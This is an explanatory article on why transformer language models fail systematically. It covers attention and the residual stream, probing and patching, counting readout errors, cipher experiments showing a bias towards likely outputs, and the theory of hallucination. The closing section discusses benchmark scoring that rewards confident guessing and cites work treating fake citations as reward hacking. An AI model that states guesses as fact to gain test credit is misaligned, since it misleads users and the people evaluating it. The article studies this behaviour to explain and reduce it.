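# Why transformer language models fail in systematic ways: training objective, architecture and internal mechanism

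## How does a transformer language model work, and how do researchers look inside it?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their output by running such a model repeatedly, one token at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Most current language models keep only the decoder.

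The errors of these models follow patterns. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the reported cases. Models trained on "A is B" often cannot supply A when the question gives B. They can fail to combine two facts that are both available to them. They miscount, and their multiplication breaks down as the numbers get longer. In arithmetic they can get the first digit of an answer right and the last one wrong, although the last digit is easier to work out. Other failures appear only when someone changes a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question or the names in a word problem.

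Song and colleagues sort these cases into fundamental failures that appear across many tasks, limitations specific to one domain, and robustness problems, where a model that succeeds at a task fails when the wording changes. The newest systems they discuss are from roughly the generation of OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, so their survey is a better guide to the kinds of errors models make than to how often a model of late 2026 makes them.

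### From a prompt to the next token

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied a prompt short enough to follow all the way through. It contains a question about the capital of France with its answer, then a question about the capital of Poland, and ends at the "A:" where the second answer should begin. The correct next token is "Warsaw". They used GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from OpenAI.

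Before text enters the network, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the original English–German transformer. A common word such as "capital" has its own token, while a rare word is split into several. The network receives only each token's number in the vocabulary, which carries no record of the token's spelling.

The network uses that number to look up a row in a table, the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 Medium, whose values are learned during training. To represent word order, GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that most newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which encode position later, inside the attention computation.

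Each position in the prompt now has a vector, and the vectors pass up through the layers. A layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network"). Both blocks work by addition:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each component reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in, and whatever one layer has written stays there unless a later layer cancels it. (Real models also rescale the vector before each block. Interpretability papers usually leave this step, layer normalization, out of the equations.)

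Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. An attention block contains several heads that work side by side, eight of them in the original design. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. For all positions at once:

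Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ is a table with a score for every pair of positions. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at a position is the weighted average of the values, and another learned matrix maps this output back to the width of the residual stream. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal.

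M is the causal mask. Its entry for positions i and j is 0 when j is at or before i, and minus infinity when j comes later. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get zero weight. In the question about Poland, the vector at "capital" can include information from "What is the" but not from "Poland", which comes later. This holds in every layer, so only positions from "Poland" onward can combine the two words.

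The MLP block then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the original design it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, with a middle stage four times as wide as the residual stream; later models replace the max with other functions. Researchers commonly interpret the block as a memory. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors and the second as a store of vectors, each added in proportion to how strongly its detector responds.

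After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, the one above the colon, by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write out this sum, which for "Warsaw" has one term from each attention head, one from each MLP block, and one from the original embedding. Much interpretability research depends on this decomposition.

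Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer without layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best such a model can do is reproduce the statistics of token pairs, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Anything beyond that, including any use of the word "Poland" at a position occupied by a colon, requires the attention and MLP blocks.

The network's computation ends with a probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program then appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

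### Training on true text, generating from its own

The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce the next-token loss, which for a text of tokens t₁, t₂, … and weights θ is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so a lower loss means that the model gives the training text a higher probability. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, and it gives a comma the same weight as a key step in a calculation.

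During training, the model receives the true earlier tokens as input, even where it would have predicted different ones, a method called teacher forcing. This makes training fast because the model can make predictions for every position in one pass over a text, while the causal mask prevents each prediction from using the token it is meant to predict. In use, there is no true text to supply, so the model generates autoregressively, with each token it produces, right or wrong, becoming part of the input for the next step.

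People often use "next-token prediction" to mean both training with teacher forcing and generating text, and argue about the two as if they were the same. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) separate them because they fail in different ways. During generation, a model that predicts the next token well can still make a mistake that leads to more errors later. On some tasks, teacher forcing can fail to train a good next-token predictor in the first place.

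Developers usually train the model further before releasing it. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, typically instructions with good responses, and so changes which continuations the model assigns high probability. Reinforcement learning has the model generate whole answers, scores them by human preference or an automatic check, and changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

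### Four ways to look inside

Anyone with a model's weights can record every vector it computes, but the numbers aren't labeled. Researchers who want to explain a failure mostly rely on four tools, two for finding out what a vector contains and two for what a component does.

A linear probe is a small linear model that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors, then tests on examples that were not in its training data. For example, a researcher might test whether a probe can read the length of a list from the vector at layer 10. The probe is kept linear because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the vector. *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark on counting repeated actions in video, argues that a linear probe on the last layer's vector has no more capacity than the model's own output step, because the unembedding is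 also a linear map, apart from normalization. Anything the probe recovers was therefore available to the output step, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training and can show, for example, which token the model would favour if it stopped at layer 18.

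Merullo and colleagues tracked the model's ranking of next tokens layer by layer for the prompt about Poland. Over the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" moves up. By layer 18, the top token at the final position is "Poland", which only attention can have brought there. At layer 19's MLP block, the top token changes to "Warsaw", and it stays "Warsaw" through the last layer. The researchers found the same sequence, first the thing asked about and then the answer, in several models up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and for other tasks such as putting verbs into the past tense.

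Vectors in the middle of a network may not be in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in two models with 32 billion parameters, the logit lens can barely recover the final token until the last phase of processing, while a trained lens recovers it much earlier. A common remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer and applies it before the unembedding.

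Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, ran a tuned lens over passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced roughly 80 percent of those early predictions. The lens itself could account for some of this, because a trained correction also predicts frequent words when it has little information. Gupta and colleagues ran control tests on the lens and concluded that the pattern comes from the layers themselves.

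In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, takes a vector from one run, puts it in the corresponding place in the other, and lets the computation continue. If the output changes, the vector carried information that the output depends on. Gupta and colleagues used this method to study at what depth a model settles on the kind of answer to give. They took vectors from a question about sentiment, where the options are "positive" and "negative", and placed them in a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still produced a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one.

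Merullo and colleagues also saved what the layer-19 MLP block had added in the Poland run and inserted it while the model processed a repeating string of unrelated words, "table mug free China". "Beijing" rose to the top of the model's predictions, although the string doesn't mention capitals. The block's output had apparently worked as a general instruction to go from country to capital. The effect was inconsistent across the full set of countries. On average, the right capital rose from about tenth place to third. It reached first place in 21.3 percent of cases, but the insertion had no real effect in about 37 percent. The researchers also had to replace the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 together, so attributing the effect to the single block at layer 19 simplifies what the network does.

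In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average over many inputs, then measure what the model can no longer do. For example, they can ablate some of a model's MLP blocks and test whether it can still name a capital. Merullo and colleagues found that the MLP blocks in the middle and later layers were crucial when the answer had to come from what the model had learned in training. When the answer was in the prompt, the model did comparatively well without them. This fits the division of labour above, in which attention copies from the prompt and MLP blocks supply stored associations. Ablation and patching can both push a network into states that it never enters in ordinary use, which is one reason to treat a single result from either method with care.

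*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes two newer kinds of tool. Sparse autoencoders split a vector into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and other methods use a second model to put a vector's content into words. Attribution graphs, which *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) lists among recent advances, trace a computation through the network from component to component.

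### Four kinds of cause

When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, answers 8. It gives the same answer every time under greedy decoding. Its inputs and outputs alone don't show why, and at least four different things could be wrong.

The network might be unable to compute the answer under any setting of its weights, which is a limit of expressivity. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token, however long the problem is. The best evidence for such a limit is a mathematical proof about the design. More training cannot overcome the limit, but letting the model write out intermediate steps sometimes can, because each new token brings another pass through the layers.

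A model can also fail because suitable weights exist but training does not find them, which is a problem of learnability. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a path-finding puzzle with a simple solution, which is to start from the goal and follow the path backwards. Transformers trained with teacher forcing failed on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. In some settings, training the model to predict several future tokens at once avoided the failure. The network could evidently express the solution, so the training objective caused the failure.

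A third possibility is that training minimised the loss as intended, but the data made a wrong answer more likely than the correct one. A model that minimises next-token loss gives high probability to strings that are common in its corpus, even when a less common string is correct. Song and colleagues trace part of the models' cognitive biases to human writing that contains the same biases. They add that reinforcement learning from human feedback can amplify these biases, because the raters share them. A researcher can test for this cause by holding the task fixed and varying how common the right answer is.

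Finally, in a readout failure, the network computes the right value but fails to output it. The apples appear to be such a case. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) trained linear probes on lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. The probes recovered the length almost perfectly from every layer after the embedding, including the layer where the wrong answer takes over. Ablating one late MLP block changed the wrong output. Venkatesh concludes that a model that lacks the count needs better training or a better architecture, but if the count is present and lost before the output, researchers need to find the component that intercepts it.

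This finding fits poorly with the survey literature, in which Song and colleagues report that much of the work on counting attributes failures to architecture and representation, including tokenization and position encoding. Venkatesh tested five small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on short lists, so architecture and representation may still limit counting on longer lists. But *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) also supports the finding. It tested seven models and examined only their wrong answers. A probe still recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of these cases, though it did not work beyond the range of counts it was trained on.

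The four causes can also occur together. Something in training must have given Llama's MLP block its preference for 8. If it was the frequency of certain numbers in certain kinds of text, the error is a readout failure that originated in the training data. Repairing the block would not change whatever in the training produced the preference.

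## Why do models do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string?

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, because they are trained to predict internet text. The prediction applies even to decoding a simple cipher, which has exactly one right answer regardless of how often people write that sentence. For the same reason, the paper predicted that models would do better on tasks that internet text often illustrates than on rarer versions that are no harder.

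Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and wraps around from z to a. With a shift of 13, called rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, so web text contains a lot of it.

### How a likely wrong answer can beat an unlikely right one

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to a product:

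P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the prior, the probability of the output text without considering the input. P(input | output) is the likelihood, which measures how well the output accounts for the input. In a cipher, the true likelihood is zero for every message except the correct one, so the prior shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are never that exact. If it gives a wrong message a likelihood slightly above zero, a large enough prior can make that message score higher than the correct one.

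One of the test sentences reads, when decoded correctly, "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" would be "bja", so the two differ by one letter. Suppose a model estimates a likelihood of 0.95 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", and that after "a bridge of their" it gives "own" a prior of 0.5 and "owl" a prior of 0.0005. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

own: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

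owl: 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.000475

If "own" and "owl" are the only candidates, "own" gets 91 percent of the probability, even though the likelihood from the cipher strongly favours "owl". GPT-4 answered "own". If the model were better at the cipher and gave "own" a likelihood of only 0.0001, "owl" would get about 90 percent. Task frequency matters because a model that has seen few examples of a cipher will have noisier likelihoods, so the prior will determine more of its answers.

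The formula describes the problem a network is trained to solve. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network computes the two factors separately. A system that solves the problem approximately should make errors of this kind however it works inside.

"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that the probability of the input would matter less than the probability of the output, since networks can usually apply what they have learned to new inputs. When encoding text into rot-13, GPT-4 scored 21 percent on likely sentences and 11 percent on unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect. The large exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where a model can't work out the answer from the name and must have seen it in training.

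### The experiments of 2023

To test the effect of output probability, McCoy and colleagues used 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices as the likely set. For the less likely set, they used another language model to replace some words with improbable but grammatical ones of the same length, measured in letters or tokens. For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of those altered sentences, leaving the first and last in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They measured probability with GPT-2, an older model. For the ciphers, they also checked that the encoded inputs were about equally probable in all three sets, so that only the outputs differed in probability.

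They gave these sentences to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with greedy decoding. The prompts named the cipher and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences and 13 percent of the least likely. It showed the same tendency on other tasks with one right answer:

| Task | Likely output | Unlikely output |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
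| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

In the article task, an unlikely output nearly always comes from an unlikely input, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects, although extra experiments suggested that the output was responsible. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added results for Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five models and five tasks, output probability had a significant effect in all but two cases, and in one of those Gemini had decoded no ciphers.

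The errors are perhaps better evidence for the Bayesian account than the averages are. McCoy and colleagues also changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, as with "owl". Both models restored the plausible word more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 wrote "others" for "otters" and "big responsibility" for "beige responsibility". It could hardly decode a shift of 10, and its answers there had little to do with the input. They differed from the correct text by an average of 68 single-letter edits, against about 3 for rot-13, and many were famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The formula predicts such answers when the likelihood is nearly flat, because the output then depends almost entirely on the prior.

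Some errors, however, replace the correct word with one that is rarer in ordinary text. At a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption". The instructions had mentioned ciphers, and this apparently influenced the decoded message. So the relevant prior is the probability of a string given the prompt, which can differ a lot from its frequency on the web.

For task frequency, the researchers counted mentions of each shift in C4, a large collection of web text, and had the models decode the same likely sentences at all 25 shifts. The most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 scored 82 percent at a shift of 1, 76 percent at 3 and at least 50 percent at 13, but less than 3 percent at every other shift. It managed only 2 percent on rot-2, which takes less counting than rot-3 or rot-13. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2 in web text. (The journal version compares rot-13 with rot-12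 and finds the same contrast.)

Frequency doesn't fully predict accuracy here. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published, may contain a different mixture of forum posts and explanatory text than C4.

Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse. Lists of numbers served as a control, since ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted 82 percent of these correctly in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order. Counting accuracy was also more closely related to how common the correct number was than to how large it was.

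These results link the errors more firmly to the statistics of text than to next-token prediction itself. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favour likely word sequences, and that any statistical learner would do better on frequent tasks. They also left instruction tuning out of their analysis because it makes up a much smaller part of training.

### When the model writes out its steps

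Most of these prompts asked for an answer straight away. Letting GPT-4 decode a message letter by letter raised its accuracy considerably, but the model still did better on likely sentences and common shifts. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to separate the causes. They used seven-letter strings, each two tokens long, and sorted them into five groups by the probability GPT-2 gave them. The most likely group includes words such as "shrines", and the least likely includes strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decoded the strings at every shift, writing down each letter before the full string.

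In a statistical model of GPT-4's results, accuracy depended on the probability of the word, on how common the shift was in web text, and on how far the model had to move each letter. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the last effect as noisy reasoning, in which every step has some chance of going wrong. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. This makes sense if the model can take the shorter way round the alphabet, because moving a letter back 25 places is the same as moving it forward one. A shift of 13 would then need the most steps, but accuracy jumped there, which suggests that the model had partly memorised that popular cipher. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, since it was nearly perfect on an equivalent puzzle with numbers in place of letters.

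The counts for rot-13 show where output probability had its effect. GPT-4 got 70 of 100 likely words right and 26 of 100 unlikely ones. Yet the letters it had written down spelled the correct word in 16 cases in each group. The whole difference arose when the model put the letters together:

| Rot-13, GPT-4 | Likely words | Unlikely words |
|---|---|---|
| Letters right, answer right | 15 | 7 |
| Letters right, answer wrong | 1 | 9 |
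| Letters wrong, answer right | 55 | 19 |
| Letters wrong, answer wrong | 29 | 65 |

Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes S, T, A, Z and then answers "STAY". This correction helps if the Z was a mistake but hurts if the word really was "STAZ". At a shift of 4, GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters for 34 likely words and only one unlikely word. It may have had no memorised mapping from cipher to word to fall back on at that shift.

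OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was a harder test for the theory because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, so next-token prediction was no longer the only major influence. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the earlier tasks and used four of them to test the effect of output probability. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely outputs to 92 percent for the most likely. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported its length, and on all four tasks o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

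The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared in o1, but it returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for instance by having the model sort words that all began with "i" or by combining a rare cipher with an unlikely message. On acronyms, o1 was almost equally accurate when joining first letters (100 percent) and second letters (99.9 percent), but it needed far more tokens for the second letters.

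The researchers propose two explanations for the remaining effect. Generating the chain of thought may itself favour likely text, as it did in GPT-4. Or, if o1 compares several lines of reasoning, it may tend to select the one whose answer looks more plausible. They couldn't test either explanation because they couldn't see o1's reasoning.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the comparison between likely and unlikely outputs on current models, so nobody knows how large the effect is now. The nearest test is in *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of automatic prompt-writing that reuses the cipher task. With a short instruction and step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44 percent of the words, GPT-4o 80 percent, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, 98 percent at its highest reasoning effort. But all the words came from the most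 likely group, the easy half of the original experiment, so the results don't show how much worse these models do on unlikely words.

Two benchmarks give limited evidence that models do worse on unlikely text, though neither controls output probability as the earlier experiments did. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o at a shift of 12 got 36 percent of natural texts exactly right and 20 percent of random ones, in the condition where it scored best. One breakdown of rot-13 errors in *CipherBank* (2025) attributes 38 percent to names and only 1.4 percent to failures of reasoning. Names are hard to guess from context, so they are roughly where a model that relies on its prior should make errors.

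Researchers can also measure a prior directly. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, showed three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings give no evidence for any shift, so averaging a model's log-probabilities over many strings leaves only its built-in preferences. None of the models treated the shifts as equally probable. The two Gemma 3 models concentrated on a few small shifts, while Llama 3.2 spread its preferences more widely. This confirms that these small, recent models have the uneven prior the argument depends on, but it doesn't show how often that prior causes a wrong answer.

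Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested the effect of task familiarity in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* They gave eight models well-known probability puzzles and disguised versions of them. Performance fell by more than 20 percent on the disguised versions.

For ciphers, a practical remedy is to let the model write and run a program, which shifts "owl" as reliably as "own". McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better with this tool. However, GPT-4's difficulty ratings were a poor guide to when it needed a program. In their 2023 work, McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate fifteen questions it had just got wrong on a scale from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard), and it rated all of them 1.

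### Do people make the same errors?

People also read likely sentences more easily than unlikely ones, do better on tasks they have practised, and correct implausible text. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi found in 2013 that readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues cite this result and expect people decoding the "owl" sentence to often write "own" too.

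If so, the error isn't evidence that language models differ from people. It would still fit the Bayesian explanation, which applies to anything that uses expectations to interpret uncertain input. Replacing an unlikely word with a likely one is also often useful, since most sentences that end in "a bridge of their owl" contain a typo.

It is harder to find a human parallel for the gap between shifts. Someone who can decode rot-1 and rot-3 by counting along the alphabet can presumably also decode rot-2, where GPT-4 scored 2 percent. McCoy and colleagues expect people to perform more consistently across shifts because they can hold a procedure in working memory and apply it deliberately. A fair comparison would then let the model write out its steps, and when o1 did so, it nearly closed the gap on the standard tests. None of these studies tested people on the ciphers, so human performance is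 still only a prediction.

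## Why do models guess when they do not know a fact?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact.

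In the cipher experiments, the input determined the answer, but the model's tendency to produce likely text sometimes led it to a different one. A person's name doesn't determine their birthday, so a model that never learned the date can only rely on that tendency if it gives one. It could still answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining (the initial training on next-token loss, which produces a "base model") creates the guesses, and that later training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing. They published a revised version of their paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

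### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

Suppose a set of plausible texts consists of valid texts V and errors E, and the training data contain no errors. A model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

Kalai and colleagues compare this rate with performance on a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. Any language model can do the task by calling a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of examples that this rule gets wrong, then

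err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof covers both ways the rule can fail. If the rule accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice what the text adds to err_iiv. If the rule rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model puts about as much total probability on texts below the threshold as the training distribution does, so the rest of that probability must go to errors.

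A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its calibration error, δ, is large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low overall, multiplying them all by a constant would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. In OpenAI's own tests, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

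The argument applies to any system fitted to a distribution of text using a finite sample, including systems that aren't transformers or don't write one token at a time. A different architecture might avoid some errors, but it couldn't learn a birthday that is missing from the data.

### Birthdays that appear once

To get a number out of the bound, Kalai and colleagues consider facts with no pattern behind them, where knowing one answer doesn't help with any other. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of the N training examples that are the only one to answer their question. With at least 99 percent probability,

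err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/m is about 0.005. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday examples are singletons, perhaps because the date appears only in one obituary. With 100 million examples the third term is about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must produce a wrong date at least 18 percent of the time. With 1 million examples the third term grows to 0.118, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8 percent. Kalai and colleagues' own summary, that 20 percent singletons means at least 20 percent hallucinations, is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

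Singletons help estimate how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. They aren't necessarily the facts the model gets wrong. Suppose ten birthday mentions consist of six of Einstein's, two of Marie Curie's, and one each for two little-known people. Two of the ten are singletons, so Turing's method estimates a 20 percent chance that the next mention will be of someone new. The training data contain no information about that person's birthday.

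Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly tight. They construct a calibrated model that reproduces every date in its training data, including singletons, and picks a date at random for everyone else. For large N, its error rate is about the singleton rate. For each question, the model abstains at the same rate as in the training text. This doesn't help much, because an "I don't know" in the text depends on what its writer knew, not on what the model has learned.

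Capitals of countries appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero, and so is the lower bound on errors. Models rarely get them wrong. Invented references, a well-known type of hallucination, are harder for the theory to explain, because the titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on web pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, the singleton rate explains only some hallucinations, and the way networks store facts explains others.

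### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework does not define truth separately from the training distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is correct. The 2025 version largely avoids this problem because V can include true statements that the training distribution lacks. It still assumes error-free training data, but real data contain errors, which would probably make models worse.

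Other theoretical papers, such as *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), argue that hallucination cannot be eliminated. Some of these proofs show that no computable system can verify every truth. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though it isn't very useful. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since later training can sacrifice calibration.

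The more practical objection is that a model that abstains more often also withholds correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time and reports 75 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to withhold. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25 percent error rate, cutting errors to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. Developers may reasonably decide that this loss is too great. Better discrimination would reduce it, but that requires the model to have some internal signal of what it knows.

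### What a wrong answer costs on a test

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Even a random birthday earns 1/365 of a point. A test can change this by subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes the expected score of an answer

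p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so a model that is 60 percent sure has an expected loss of 0.6 points if it answers. With a penalty of 1 point, it would have an expected gain of 0.2 points.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit but may still score an abstention below a reasonable answer that contains factual errors. Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, shows how much the scoring matters:

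| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Correct minus wrong | −56.2 | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini. But when told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini had apparently been abstaining on some questions it could have guessed correctly.

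Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question in the main benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. They tested open rubrics on four models, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. All four models did better with the method under open rubrics, including when the stated penalty was zero.

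But stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

The evidence that test scoring causes hallucinations is weaker than the evidence that it rewards them. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, says that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. The proposed effect is indirect, because developers choose data and training methods partly by benchmark scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that the research doesn't separate the effect of this incentive from a model's inability to retrieve a fact. Its experiment compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable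 ones. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, so missing knowledge alone wouldn't explain a difference in behaviour.

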